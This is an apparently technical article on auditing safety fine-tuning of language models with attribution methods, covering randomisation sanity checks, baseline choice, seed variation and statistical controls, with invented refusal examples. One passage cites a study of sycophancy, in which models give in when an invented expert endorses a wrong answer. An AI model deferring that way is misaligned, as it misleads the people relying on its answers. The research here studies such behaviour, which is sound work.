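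The revisions did not produce a dependable ranking either. The order of the methods changed considerably between the original test and the entropy version, and a control that assigned random scores did not always rank last. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests at between about 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Entropy would be a particularly poor guide for an audit. If "kill" and "Python" swapped scores, the histogram, and therefore the entropy, would stay the same.

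### Text models and recent failures

Multiplying by the input seems to do less harm in text than in images. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model BERT to label film reviews as positive or negative, then randomised its weights from the top layer down. The median cosine similarity between the Integrated Gradients scores before and after randomisation fell close to zero, whereas the method's heatmaps for photographs kept the structure of the image. The researchers' explanation is that summing the scores for a word's embedding coordinates tends to cancel positive and negative contributions, so little of the input's pattern survives. Training on shuffled labels also visibly changed the word scores.

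This is encouraging for auditing language models with Integrated Gradients, but the evidence is thin. The averaged results cover ten examples, and BERT was sorting reviews into two classes, which is very different from a chatbot deciding whether to refuse.

Some newer methods still fail. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) introduced SplitLRP, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output score back layer by layer, dividing it at each step among the units that contributed. SplitLRP first splits the network into two networks with no negative weights whose difference equals the original output. Zimmermann and Loho randomised the last three layers of VGG16, an image classifier, and compared the heatmaps for 566 images before and after.

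| Method | Signed rank correlation | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Deconvolution (a forerunner of guided backpropagation) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| SplitLRP, four versions | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.45–0.56 |

After randomisation, SplitLRP ranked the pixels almost exactly as before. Zimmermann and Loho explain this by the absence of negative weights, which makes gradients grow so large as they pass back through the network that the last layers hardly matter. Developers often fine-tune only the last layers of an image classifier, and SplitLRP would be a bad choice for auditing those changes. This weakness doesn't show up in its results on other benchmarks. In one version, its highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 87% of images, compared with 80% for Integrated Gradients.

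Judged by SSIM alone, SplitLRP would look slightly more sensitive to the weights than Integrated Gradients. Randomisation can lower a heatmap's SSIM by stretching or squeezing the scores without changing their ranking. If every score doubled, for example, Δφ would equal the original heatmap, and an auditor would conclude that the highest-scoring features had gained the most influence, whatever training had done.

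Cosine similarity can mislead in the same way. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image model with a built-in heatmap. After complete randomisation of the model, the overlap between the old and new top tenth of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the cosine similarity between the old and new heatmaps was 0.963, because both are smooth and have no negative values, and any two heatmaps like that score high.

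A method may also depend on some layers much more than on others. *FedXCrop* (2026) used Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, to produce heatmaps for a crop-disease model. Randomising the final classifier cut Grad-CAM's rank correlation to 0.39 but SmoothGrad's only to 0.75. SmoothGrad's was 0.81 when the last block of layers was randomised as well, and fell to 0.32 and below only once the randomisation reached earlier layers. The check used just 40 images, but an auditor of a model with a retrained classifier would want to know about a gap that size.

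Tests described as complete can still leave trained weights in place. The randomised copies in *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) keep their normalisation layers. The randomised vision transformer, a network of the same general type as most language models, also keeps its embeddings and part of its attention mechanism. The highest rank correlation on that transformer was 0.454, and it is hard to tell how much of this comes from the attribution method and how much from the surviving weights.

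### Why a pass says little about a small change

Sarpong and Commey call the two randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. Passing them is even weaker evidence that a method can audit alignment training, because randomisation destroys the model, while alignment training may leave most of its behaviour unchanged.

Write $\theta$ for the weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the update that training adds to them. If the update is small and the scores vary smoothly with the weights, then

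$$\Delta\phi_i \approx \sum_k \frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial \theta_k}\,\Delta\theta_k$$

The attribution difference depends on how the score responds to weight changes near the base model in the direction that training took. A randomisation test compares the base model with a network whose weights are very far from it. The scores can differ completely between those two networks and still respond wrongly, or hardly at all, to the update under audit.

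Noise is the simplest reason a method can pass the randomisation test and still miss what training changed. Suppose randomising the weights typically moves the score of "kill" by 1, training moves it by 0.03, and each score has an error of 0.05. The method passes easily but has almost no chance of detecting the training effect. Binder and colleagues showed that noise even helps a method pass. A method that returned new random numbers on every run would do very well on the test, but it would also find large "changes" between a model and itself. Rerunning the method on one model exposes that problem but not noisy gradients, which are the same on every run. The auditor therefore also needs to measure how far the scores move after a slight weight change that has no bearing on refusals.

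In checking the reliability of their tests, Hedström and colleagues added a little noise to the weights and gave a test credit if its results stayed much the same. That is reasonable for someone choosing a method for general use, but an auditor of alignment training is looking for changes that slight.

A method can also respond to a change but attribute it to the wrong word. For example, software could compute every word's score correctly but, through a bug, assign each score to the next word. Rank correlation and cosine similarity stay the same when both models' scores are shifted in the same way, so this software would get exactly the same results on the randomisation tests as a correct version. But if training lowered the score of "kill" by 0.7, the auditor would see no change in "kill" and a drop of 0.7 in the next word, "a". Real errors are less regular, but a test that measures only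 how much the scores changed can't detect that they are on the wrong words.

### Testing the update alone

A test closer to the audit would leave the base model intact and interfere only with the update. Since $\theta_{\text{aligned}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta\theta$, an auditor who has both sets of weights can do this in several ways:

1. Remove the update from one layer at a time by restoring that layer's base weights.
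2. Shrink the whole update to three quarters, half and a quarter of its size.
3. Replace the update with a random one of the same size in each layer, many times over.

Each time the auditor removes part of the update, they recompute the output and the scores. Removing the whole update restores the base model and so gives the original Δφ. With LoRA, the auditor can switch off the added matrices.

Removing the training change layer by layer would reveal the kind of blind spot that SplitLRP has. If restoring the last few layers undoes most of the change in the refusal logit but does not change the word scores, then either the method is insensitive to those layers or they contribute a uniform shift, which would show up in the offset. A model with one layer restored is still slightly unnatural, so Binder and colleagues' objection to implausible networks applies to it too, though far less than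 to a randomised model.

Scaling down the weight update and recomputing the attributions helps an auditor tell signal from noise. The scores needn't change in proportion to the update. But if the Δφ of "kill" is −0.7 at full size, +0.4 at three quarters and −0.9 at half, while the output changes smoothly, the auditor has little reason to trust any of the three values.

The random updates give a range of differences to compare with the real one. Suppose the real Δφ of "kill" is −0.7, and 99 random updates give values between −0.2 and 0.2. If the real update were no different from a random one, it would have only a 1 in 100 chance of producing the largest of the 100 changes.

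This is an easy test to pass, however. A random update to $n$ weights moves a score by roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the most that any update of the same size could. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about one part in 84,000. Most random updates will therefore barely change the scores or the model's answers, and nearly any trained update would stand out against them. A trained update also has more structure than a random one. A LoRA update is confined to a few directions in each layer, and a fair random version should be too.

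Adapting the shuffled-label test would give a more demanding comparison. The auditor fine-tunes the base model on the same prompts with the same settings, but assigns the refusals and helpful answers to prompts at random. This update comes from real training on the same text and is likely to be much closer in size and structure to the one under audit, but it mainly lacks the link between dangerous requests and refusals. If "kill" loses as much influence after this training as it did after the safety training, the loss probably comes from fine-tuning on these prompts in general rather than from the model learning which requests are dangerous.

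## How the choice of baseline changes the answer

To measure what "kill" adds to a refusal, an auditor has to choose a baseline, which is the set of numbers that replaces the word in the input. The word's place can't be left empty because every input position in a neural network must hold some numbers.

In the game theory behind Shapley values, a player can be absent from the game. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that a machine-learning feature has no equivalent state, and that a value chosen to stand for "missing" may have a meaning of its own. They imagine a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Integrated Gradients multiplies by a feature's distance from the baseline, so with a baseline of zero, a blood sugar reading of zero gets an attribution of zero, even though it would be fatal.

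The choice of baseline therefore determines what an attribution explains. For weather and climate models, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) suggests using the normal conditions for the day, an earlier reference forecast or another run of the same forecast. The scores would differ with each baseline because they would explain why the prediction differs from that particular baseline.

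### One change, two signs

The choice can reverse the sign of an attribution difference. Suppose the output is a weighted sum, training raises one feature's weight from 1 to 2, and the feature's value is 0.4. For a weighted sum, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give

$$\Delta\phi_i = \Delta w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

where $\Delta w_i$ is the change in weight.

| Baseline | Score in base model | Score in aligned model | Δφ | Change in offset |
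|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.7 |

Both rows are correct. A value of 0.4 raises the output compared with a baseline of 0 and lowers it compared with a baseline of 0.7, and both effects are stronger after training. In each row, the last two columns add up to 0.4, the actual change in output. The baseline only determines how that change is divided between the feature and the offset.

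The gradient needs no baseline, and in this example it rises by 1 regardless of the feature's value. Gradient × input implicitly uses a baseline of zero.

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed that a baseline can make attributions differ between two models that behave identically. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same images with values shifted to between −1 and 0, adjusting the first-layer biases to cancel the shift. The two networks had the same weights and gave the same output for every image. Their gradients were also the same, but gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero produced different heatmaps for the two networks.

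A baseline of zero means black for the first network and white for the second, so the two heatmaps compared the input with different images. When Kindermans and colleagues used the darkest pixel value as the baseline for each network, the Integrated Gradients heatmaps matched. This failed when the shift varied across the image. They made a drawing of a cat appear in the heatmap for a digit by adding a carefully chosen faint pattern to the inputs.

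Shifting the baseline by the same amount as the input would have solved the problem in every case, because the distance between them and the gradients along the path would stay the same. The same problem can arise in full fine-tuning, which can move a language model's embeddings. If every embedding moved by the same vector and the next layer cancelled the move, a zero baseline would stay at zero and produce a false difference in the attributions. The average embedding would move by that vector too, so using it as the baseline would avoid the error.

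### How far the results move

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several baselines for representing missing information in photographs, and each had a drawback. A solid colour hides any part of the object that has that colour. The image furthest from the original in pixel values avoids this, but contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy favours fine detail, because smooth areas hardly change when blurred. Random noise matches some pixels by chance. Sturmfels and colleagues did not conclude which baseline was best.

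More recent measurements show that the choice of baseline can matter a great deal. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three baselines in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, using 500 photographs and a ResNet18 classifier. Their DiffID score measures how quickly the classifier's confidence rises as the highest-scoring pixels are added, compared with how quickly it falls as they are removed. A higher DiffID is better.

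| Method | Zero (black) | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Ordinary Integrated Gradients follows a straight path from the baseline to the input, while Guided and Spectral Integrated Gradients follow other paths. Changing the baseline from a black image to a blurred one nearly doubled the score of ordinary Integrated Gradients and reduced the lead of Kim and colleagues' spectral method from 0.189 to 0.010.

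Changing the baseline sometimes has little effect. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested a modified form of Integrated Gradients with twelve baselines on two networks. On one network, the deletion score was 0.537 whether the baseline was zero, the mean colour or a random colour. But on the other, one measure of instability was 1.1 with zero, 2.7 with the mean colour and 89.6 with a random colour.

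These scores assess the heatmaps of a single model, so they don't show how often a Δφ would change sign. They also can't determine which baseline is right, because tests that remove pixels need a replacement value too. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion and found that the ranking depended heavily on the replacement. They proved that even for a weighted sum, the optimal method depends on the test: gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are optimal when pixels are replaced with zero, and the plain gradient is optimal when uniform noise is added. An auditor who picks the baseline with the best deletion score may therefore be picking the one that most resembles the test.

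### Baselines for language models

For text, the usual baselines are a zero vector, the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, and the embedding of a padding or mask token. Padding tokens fill out short texts so that a model can process texts of different lengths together. Mask tokens replace words that models such as BERT learn to predict. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists eight versions of Integrated Gradients for text classifiers, which combine two baselines, two kinds of output and two step counts, so the method's name alone doesn't identify the calculation.

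Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a zero baseline in 2017, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in its Integrated Gradients scores and suggested that zero was a poor baseline for word embeddings. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argued for using the mask token instead, because pre-training teaches a model to accept it in place of any word, while an untrained padding embedding could be close to some words and far from others.

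The evidence for the mask token as a baseline is mixed. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured a model's output on texts that repeated one token, where a good baseline should give a value near zero. With 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for the mask token and 1.12 for padding. With 10 tokens, about the length of the Python question, the values were 0.48 and 0.97, and with a single token they were almost equal, at 1.36 and 1.40. So a baseline that is neutral for a long text may not be neutral for a short one.

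Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) made the opposite recommendation in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. They compared all four baselines on a RoBERTa model, a relative of BERT, that rates how goal-directed a text is. They removed the top-ranked words, or kept only those words, and measured how much the rating changed. The baseline made little difference overall, but the mask token was consistently the worst, and they chose zero. Because the test ranked words by absolute attribution score, it would not have detected a reversed sign.

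Choosing a baseline is harder for most chatbots. They are autoregressive, meaning that they learn to predict each token from the ones before it, and every position in their training data contains a real token. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that replacing a word with zeros or an arbitrary mask therefore measures how the model extrapolates to an unfamiliar input rather than the word's effect. The network still produces an output for a zero embedding, but it never learned in pre-training to treat that vector as a missing word.

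Fine-tuning doesn't train the model's response to a zero embedding either, so that response can drift. In this invented example, the output is the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "You" on the Python question. The auditor uses occlusion and tries three replacements for "kill".

| Prompt | Output in base model | Output in aligned model | Δφ of "kill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with "kill" | 1.0 | 0.4 | |
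| "kill" → zero embedding | 0.2 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| "kill" → "stop" | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| "kill" → "debug" | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The word "kill" lost influence when the baseline was either real word, but seems to have gained some when the baseline was the zero embedding. This is because training lowered the output for the zero embedding by 0.7, more than it lowered the output for the original question. Users can't enter a zero embedding, so this drop need not correspond to any change they would notice. An auditor can expose the problem by reporting the outputs as well as the scores.

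Integrated Gradients has the same weakness along its whole path. Sarpong and Commey explain that a zero baseline starts the path outside the range of the training data, where nothing has constrained the gradients. Training can change those gradients without changing the model's replies.

Using a padding token as the baseline has the same difficulty. If the software hides padding from the model, training may never have shaped the padding token's embedding. If it doesn't, fine-tuning may change that embedding, and the original and fine-tuned models will then have different baselines. Some chatbots have no padding token, and developers often reuse the end-of-text token, which has its own meaning.

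### Markers the base model has never seen

If the audited intervention is the first training on conversations, the base model may never have seen the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and their embeddings may still be close to their random initial values. In the aligned model, these markers signal that a reply is due. They are therefore likely to have large attribution differences that mostly reflect learning the chat format. They may also affect the scores of ordinary words, since the base model processes a word like "kill" in an unfamiliar context.

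One partial solution is to put the same markers in the input and the baseline. Aghababaei and colleagues did this with the tokens that RoBERTa uses to mark the start and end of a text. Those tokens then match the baseline, so Integrated Gradients scores them zero, and the auditor can concentrate on the user's words. But the base model still has to process markers that it hasn't learned to use.

Presenting the question as plain text, with labels such as "Question" and "Answer", suits the base model better but takes the aligned model away from the format it was trained on. An auditor could run both formats and check whether the signs of the attributions agree. If the developer has kept a checkpoint with chat training but no safety training, using it as the base model is better still. Both models will then have been trained on the chat markers, so the comparison isolates the safety training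 more cleanly.

### What the remedies cost

A common response is to average over many baselines. Expected Gradients, a method from Erion and colleagues that Sturmfels and colleagues describe, draws a baseline $x'$ at random from a chosen distribution $D$ and a point $\alpha$ at random along the path, then averages over many draws:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

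Averaging over baselines removes the dependence on any single baseline, but the result still depends on how the baselines are distributed. In the earlier example, if half the baselines are 0 and half are 0.7, the average Δφ is +0.05. If 60% are 0.7, it is −0.02. Reporting only the average would hide the individual results, which are +0.4 for a baseline of 0 and −0.3 for a baseline of 0.7.

Averaging also takes more computation. In the half-and-half case, the auditor needs about 200 draws to bring the standard error down to half of the 0.05 effect, even with the same draws for both models, and about 1,000 with separate draws for each. Sturmfels and colleagues found that Expected Gradients converged more slowly than Integrated Gradients with the same number of samples.

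Baselines can be drawn from real inputs, which avoids artificial endpoints. But for photographs, *Local path integration for attribution* (2023) reports that this often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. With text, a point halfway between two real prompts is still not text, and the prompts don't align, since the fourth word of one has no particular relation to the fourth word of the other. The auditor must also decide whether to draw from harmless questions, dangerous ones or a mixture, and each choice compares "kill" with something different.

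It isn't clear that the extra work improves the scores for language models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared Expected Gradients and Integrated Gradients on attention heads and other internal components instead of words. On one test of subject–verb agreement, Expected Gradients scored 1.26 and Integrated Gradients scored 1.25. On an arithmetic task about hours, Expected Gradients scored 0.77 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.91.

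Some researchers build the baseline from the model itself. Picard and colleagues generate an image that produces no activity in the network's penultimate layer. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, change the input step by step until the model's prediction is as close as possible to equal probability for every class. Both methods are for images, and in an audit both would give the base and aligned models different baselines. Subtracting one model's scores from the other's would then mix the effect of the change in the model with the effect of the change in baseline. The auditor could build the baseline from one model and use it for both, but it would not be neutral for the other model.

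Training a model to handle missing words tackles the cause. Madsen and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring tokens that the training process has replaced with a mask. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The main drawback for an auditor is that the developer has to do this in advance. Adding mask training to an existing chatbot would change the model under audit, and if later safety training used no masked prompts, the model's response to the mask could change too. Even with a well-trained mask, Integrated Gradients passes through blends of the mask and the word, and these blends never occurred in training.

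Replacing one word with another, as in the "stop" and "debug" rows, compares two inputs that are both ordinary language. It takes only two runs per model for each replacement and needs no gradients. However, the result is narrower, since it covers only the effect of using "kill" rather than "stop", and it can be hard to find replacements that fit the sentence without changing anything else. The scores also won't add up to the change in output.

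Integrated Gradients scores and the effects of editing tokens can disagree, so one can't replace the other. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared the two in a Gemma 4 model and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In ten randomly chosen examples for each model, the correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. The researchers suspect this is because most tokens have scores so small that noise matters more. Many attribution differences are also small, so noise may affect them in the same way.

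### When the signs disagree

Different baselines can give different answers even when none of them is faulty. Suppose the auditor also tries "murder" in the Python question, and the output is 1.8 in the base model and 0.7 in the aligned model. The score of "kill" relative to "murder" then goes from −0.8 to −0.3, so its Δφ is +0.5, whereas relative to "stop" it was −0.5. Training brought the output for "kill" closer to the outputs for both other words. This is consistent with the model becoming less sensitive to how alarming the verb is, but both "kill gained influence" and "kill lost influence" would be misleading summaries.

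The auditor can instead report that, on this question, using "kill" rather than "stop" raised the refusal score by 1.6 before training and 1.1 after it. Because this claim names its baseline, it remains true whatever the other baselines show. If the audit is about false refusals, "stop" is also a more relevant baseline than "murder", because a cautious user might type it instead of "kill". The auditor should choose the baseline before seeing the results, since someone choosing afterwards could pick one that gives the sign they want.

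If the sign of the change in a word's attribution depends on the baseline, and the purpose of the audit doesn't favour one baseline, the auditor shouldn't claim that the word gained or lost influence in general. They can still report that the refusal score on the full question fell from 1.0 to 0.4, because that score doesn't depend on a baseline.

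## How much attributions differ between models trained the same way

Suppose the auditor has chosen an output and a baseline, and finds that the attribution score for "kill" rose by 0.12 after safety training. If fine-tuning the same base model on recipes also moves that score by about 0.1, up or down, the rise isn't evidence that the model learned anything about danger. The auditor needs to compare the rise with control differences, which are differences in the score between models that are alike in the trait being audited.

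Attribution scores can differ between models trained the same way partly because the random seed determines the starting values of any new weights, the order of the training examples, and which parts of the network dropout switches off during training. Methods such as SHAP rely on sampling, so their scores also vary slightly from run to run. Rewording the prompt can change a score, as can training choices unrelated to the training's aim, such as the loss function.

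### Seeds, data order and sampling

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness per pool. They measured how much the top-scoring features overlapped between models that gave the same answer to the same input. On three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap most, while changing the data order or dropout reduced it less. On two image datasets, the effects of the different sources were harder to tell apart.

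These networks were trained from scratch. An aligned model starts from the base model's weights, so the largest source of variation, random initialization, is mostly absent. It returns in part when the developer adds new weights, such as LoRA matrices or a new classification layer.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is mainly about a theorem on unstable rankings, but it includes a small test of fine-tuning. The test used DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, trained on film-review sentiment with five seeds. For 14.5% of pairs of neighbouring tokens, the order of the two attribution scores was unstable across seeds. The figure was the same after one pass through the data and after three. Adding random noise to the attention weights made 88% of pairs unstable, but the noise was roughly 20 times as large as a typical fine-tuning update. An auditor who used it as a control would therefore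 greatly overestimate the variation between seeds.

Sampling adds variation even when the model stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reran SHAP on fixed models, each time drawing 100 new data rows to fill in for absent features. For a transformer trained on one large credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the most common top feature ranked first about 96 to 97% of the time. The scores changed little by the researchers' measure, which suggests that the order changed because several features had similar scores.

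An auditor can reduce this sampling error by drawing more samples, and can cancel some of it by using the same samples for both models. Neither step reduces the variation between seeds, which comes from real differences between the models.

### Classifiers that agree on almost every text

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) measured how much the words with the highest attributions differ between two models that behave almost identically. They took four pre-trained encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and added new layers to turn the encoder's output into a class. The tasks were judging the sentiment of financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews and whole film reviews, and identifying a person's profession from a biography. For each encoder and task, they trained two classifiers on the same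 data with the same settings, varying only the initial weights of the new layers. The two classifiers gave the same answer on 88 to 98% of texts.

On texts where the answers matched, they listed the top quarter of tokens for each classifier, then divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. Two random lists would score about 14%. They made the same comparison between the first classifier and an "untrained" one, whose new layers had random weights. The figures below are averages over the 16 combinations of encoder and task.

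| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

An overlap of 56% means that the lists share about 72% of their tokens. The overlap can be much lower for individual texts. Both classifiers labeled a review praising "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive, but their lists of six tokens shared only "at" and "yarn". The first list included "substance" and "coloring", and the second included "heart" and "suspense".

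The results in the second column are less damaging than they look, because the untrained classifier kept the first classifier's entire encoder, which does most of the text processing. In configurations where training had also adjusted the encoder's last two layers, the untrained classifier shared more weights with the first classifier than the second trained classifier did. In addition, the three gradient-based methods used the length of each token's gradient vector, which has no sign and so can hide a reversal.

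Zafar and colleagues also removed tokens in order of their scores until the prediction changed. For an untrained BERT classifier on film-review sentences, this took 26% of the tokens with SHAP, 41 to 43% with the other three methods and 49% in random order. The researchers count it as a failure that the methods beat random order on an untrained model. That seems too harsh, because a classifier with random weights still responds to some words more than others, and a correct method should find those words. But their advice to report the untrained model's removal score beside the trained model's is sound.

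The first column matters more for an audit. If the top words of a base model and an aligned model overlap by 56%, the difference is no larger than a new seed can produce in these classifiers. Fine-tuning a chatbot usually adds no new classification layer, so its attribution scores may vary less between seeds, but the auditor would have to measure that.

Scoring whole sentences instead of tokens improves agreement in some cases. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with SHAP on film reviews, medical abstracts and long Wikipedia articles. Sentence scores agreed better across seeds than token scores in 8 of 12 cases, but worse for all four models on the Wikipedia articles. With BERT on film reviews, the two classifiers had exactly the same top sentences in 53% of reviews, but never exactly the same top tokens. Part of this difference arises because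 the top quarter of an average review is two or three sentences but more than 50 tokens, and a longer list is harder to match exactly.

Reruns of SHAP on one model also agreed better when the software treated each sentence as a single feature. When the researchers instead added up token scores to get sentence scores, reruns agreed less well on sentences than on tokens in 8 of 12 cases. With Integrated Gradients, sentence totals were usually more stable across seeds than token scores, but in 10 of 12 cases they were also more alike between the trained and untrained models. Some of the stability may therefore come from things that training doesn't affect, such as sentence length. Scoring by sentence doesn't help with the Python question, which is only one sentence long.

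### Training details unrelated to the aim

A developer who retrains a model to change one trait often changes other settings too. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Probe* that the loss function used to train an image classifier's last layer can greatly change its heatmaps. They froze networks that had been pre-trained in different ways and trained only a classification layer on top. They compared layers trained with cross-entropy, which compares the classes with one another through softmax, to layers trained with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision.

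To assess the heatmaps, they arranged images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the image of that class. The results below are for LRP on a ResNet-50.

| Pre-training scheme | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DINO (unlabelled images) | 52% | 92% |
| MoCo v2 (unlabelled images) | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL (unlabelled images) | 48% | 66% |
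| CLIP (images with captions) | 19% | 51% |

Gairola and colleagues conclude that the training of the last layer matters much more than the pre-training scheme. Their results for B-cos networks, a type designed to be easier to explain, support this well: changing the loss raised the score by 28 to 37 points, while DINO, MoCo v2 and BYOL differed by at most 10 points under the same loss. But the table also includes a large difference between two pre-training schemes, DINO and CLIP, which are 41 points apart under binary cross-entropy, about as much as the largest effect of the loss.

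The heatmaps changed even when accuracy stayed nearly the same. In a vision transformer pre-trained with DINO, accuracy was 77.2% with cross-entropy and 77.6% with binary cross-entropy. The researchers attribute this to how the losses treat the term shared by all the logits, which cross-entropy lets drift and binary cross-entropy penalises. To illustrate, they constructed two last layers that made identical predictions but whose heatmaps scored 65.7% and 11.9%.

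If a developer retrains a classifier to remove a bias and switches the loss at the same time, the attribution difference would mix the two effects, and the effect of the loss could easily be larger. Explaining a logit difference would remove the shared term but not the effects of other settings, such as the learning rate or the number of training steps. Control models therefore need the same settings as the model under audit.

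### The first token

Some attribution scores depend more on a token's position than on its meaning. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on artificial sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. There was nothing to learn, and the classifiers performed at chance. Even so, in ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, the gradient gave much higher scores to the first position. Integrated Gradients scored positions more evenly but gave full stops higher scores than commas. These biases depended on the method, the model and the seed, and the differences between seeds were larger than random noise would produce.

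In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. They studied whether a model gives in when an invented expert endorses a wrong answer, and computed Integrated Gradients scores for 25,650 responses from five models. Depending on the model, the first token of the prompt had the highest score in 0.1% to 37.4% of responses.

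| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 37.4% |

The fifth model, Qwen3 8B, had a rate of 9.0%. When the first token scored highest, its score was typically 1.4 to 1.9 times the second-highest score. In one response, the opening word "The" scored three times as much as any other token.

An auditor who subtracted the base model's scores would probably report that instruction tuning made Llama 3 rely less on the opening word and Llama 3.1 rely on it more. Both reports could describe the scores accurately without revealing anything about deference to experts. Language models are known to direct a lot of attention to their first tokens regardless of their meaning, and further training can change this pattern as a side effect.

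The first token can also distort the results for other words if the auditor compares each word's share of the total score. Suppose "kill" scores 1.0 and "Python" scores 0.5 in both models, but the first token, "How", rises from 0.5 to 2.0. The share of "kill" falls from 50% to 29%. The auditor would conclude that the model now relies less on "kill", although its score hasn't changed.

Nguyen and colleagues left the framing text out of their main measure and repeated some tests with randomly chosen openings. An auditor can similarly put various neutral sentences before the question. If the high score moves to whichever word now comes first, it is due to the position and not the word "How". Averaging the score of "kill" over several openings and paraphrases also makes the result depend less on one wording.

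### Comparing the real difference with controls

To find out how far the score of "kill" moves for reasons unrelated to safety, the auditor can train control models:

1. Before looking at any results, choose the word, the prompts, the output, the baseline and the expected direction of the change.
2. Fine-tune several copies of the base model on harmless data, with the same number of examples, format, loss and other settings as the safety training. Give each copy a different seed and, if possible, different examples.
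3. Check that the copies refuse about as often as the base model. If they don't, they differ in the trait under audit and can't serve as controls.
4. Subtract the base model's score of "kill" from each copy's score to get the control differences.
5. Rank the real difference among them.

If safety training affects "kill" no more than harmless training does, the real difference is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With $k$ controls, the one-sided p-value is

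$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of control differences at least as large as the real one}}{k + 1}$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the real difference. Suppose the real difference is 0.12 and five controls give 0.02, −0.05, 0.09, 0.14 and −0.03. Only one control, 0.14, is larger, so p = (1 + 1)/(5 + 1), or about 0.33, which means a difference this large would not be unusual after harmless training.

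This result doesn't show that safety training left the attribution for "kill" unchanged. With five controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, so even a difference of 5.0 could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. To reach it, the auditor needs at least 19 controls, since 1/20 = 0.05, and with 19 the real difference must exceed every control difference.

An auditor who can't do 19 training runs could assume that the differences follow a bell curve. The five controls have a mean of 0.034 and a standard deviation of 0.080. A standard t-test then gives a p-value of about 0.19 for the real difference, and any difference above roughly 0.22 would give a p-value below 0.05. But five values are far too few to check the bell curve assumption.

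Repeating the safety training requires fewer training runs, if the developer allows it. Three safety-trained copies and three controls take six runs in total and can be arranged in 20 ways, so p is 1/20 if all three safety-trained copies score higher than all three controls. However, this comparison tests the effect of the training procedure, while the auditor may want to know about the particular model the developer released.

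Using more prompts doesn't make up for having few models. With a thousand prompts, an auditor can measure precisely how two models differ, but not how much of that difference came from the seed. Subtracting every pair of control models from each other doesn't help either. Five models form ten pairs, but these pairs are not independent observations, as Hwang and colleagues note about their own repeated runs.

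Every difference subtracts the same base model score, so the ranking depends only on the scores of the fine-tuned models, and an error in the base model's score can't affect the p-value. This also helps when the base model has never seen chat markers, because the control copies learn the chat format too.

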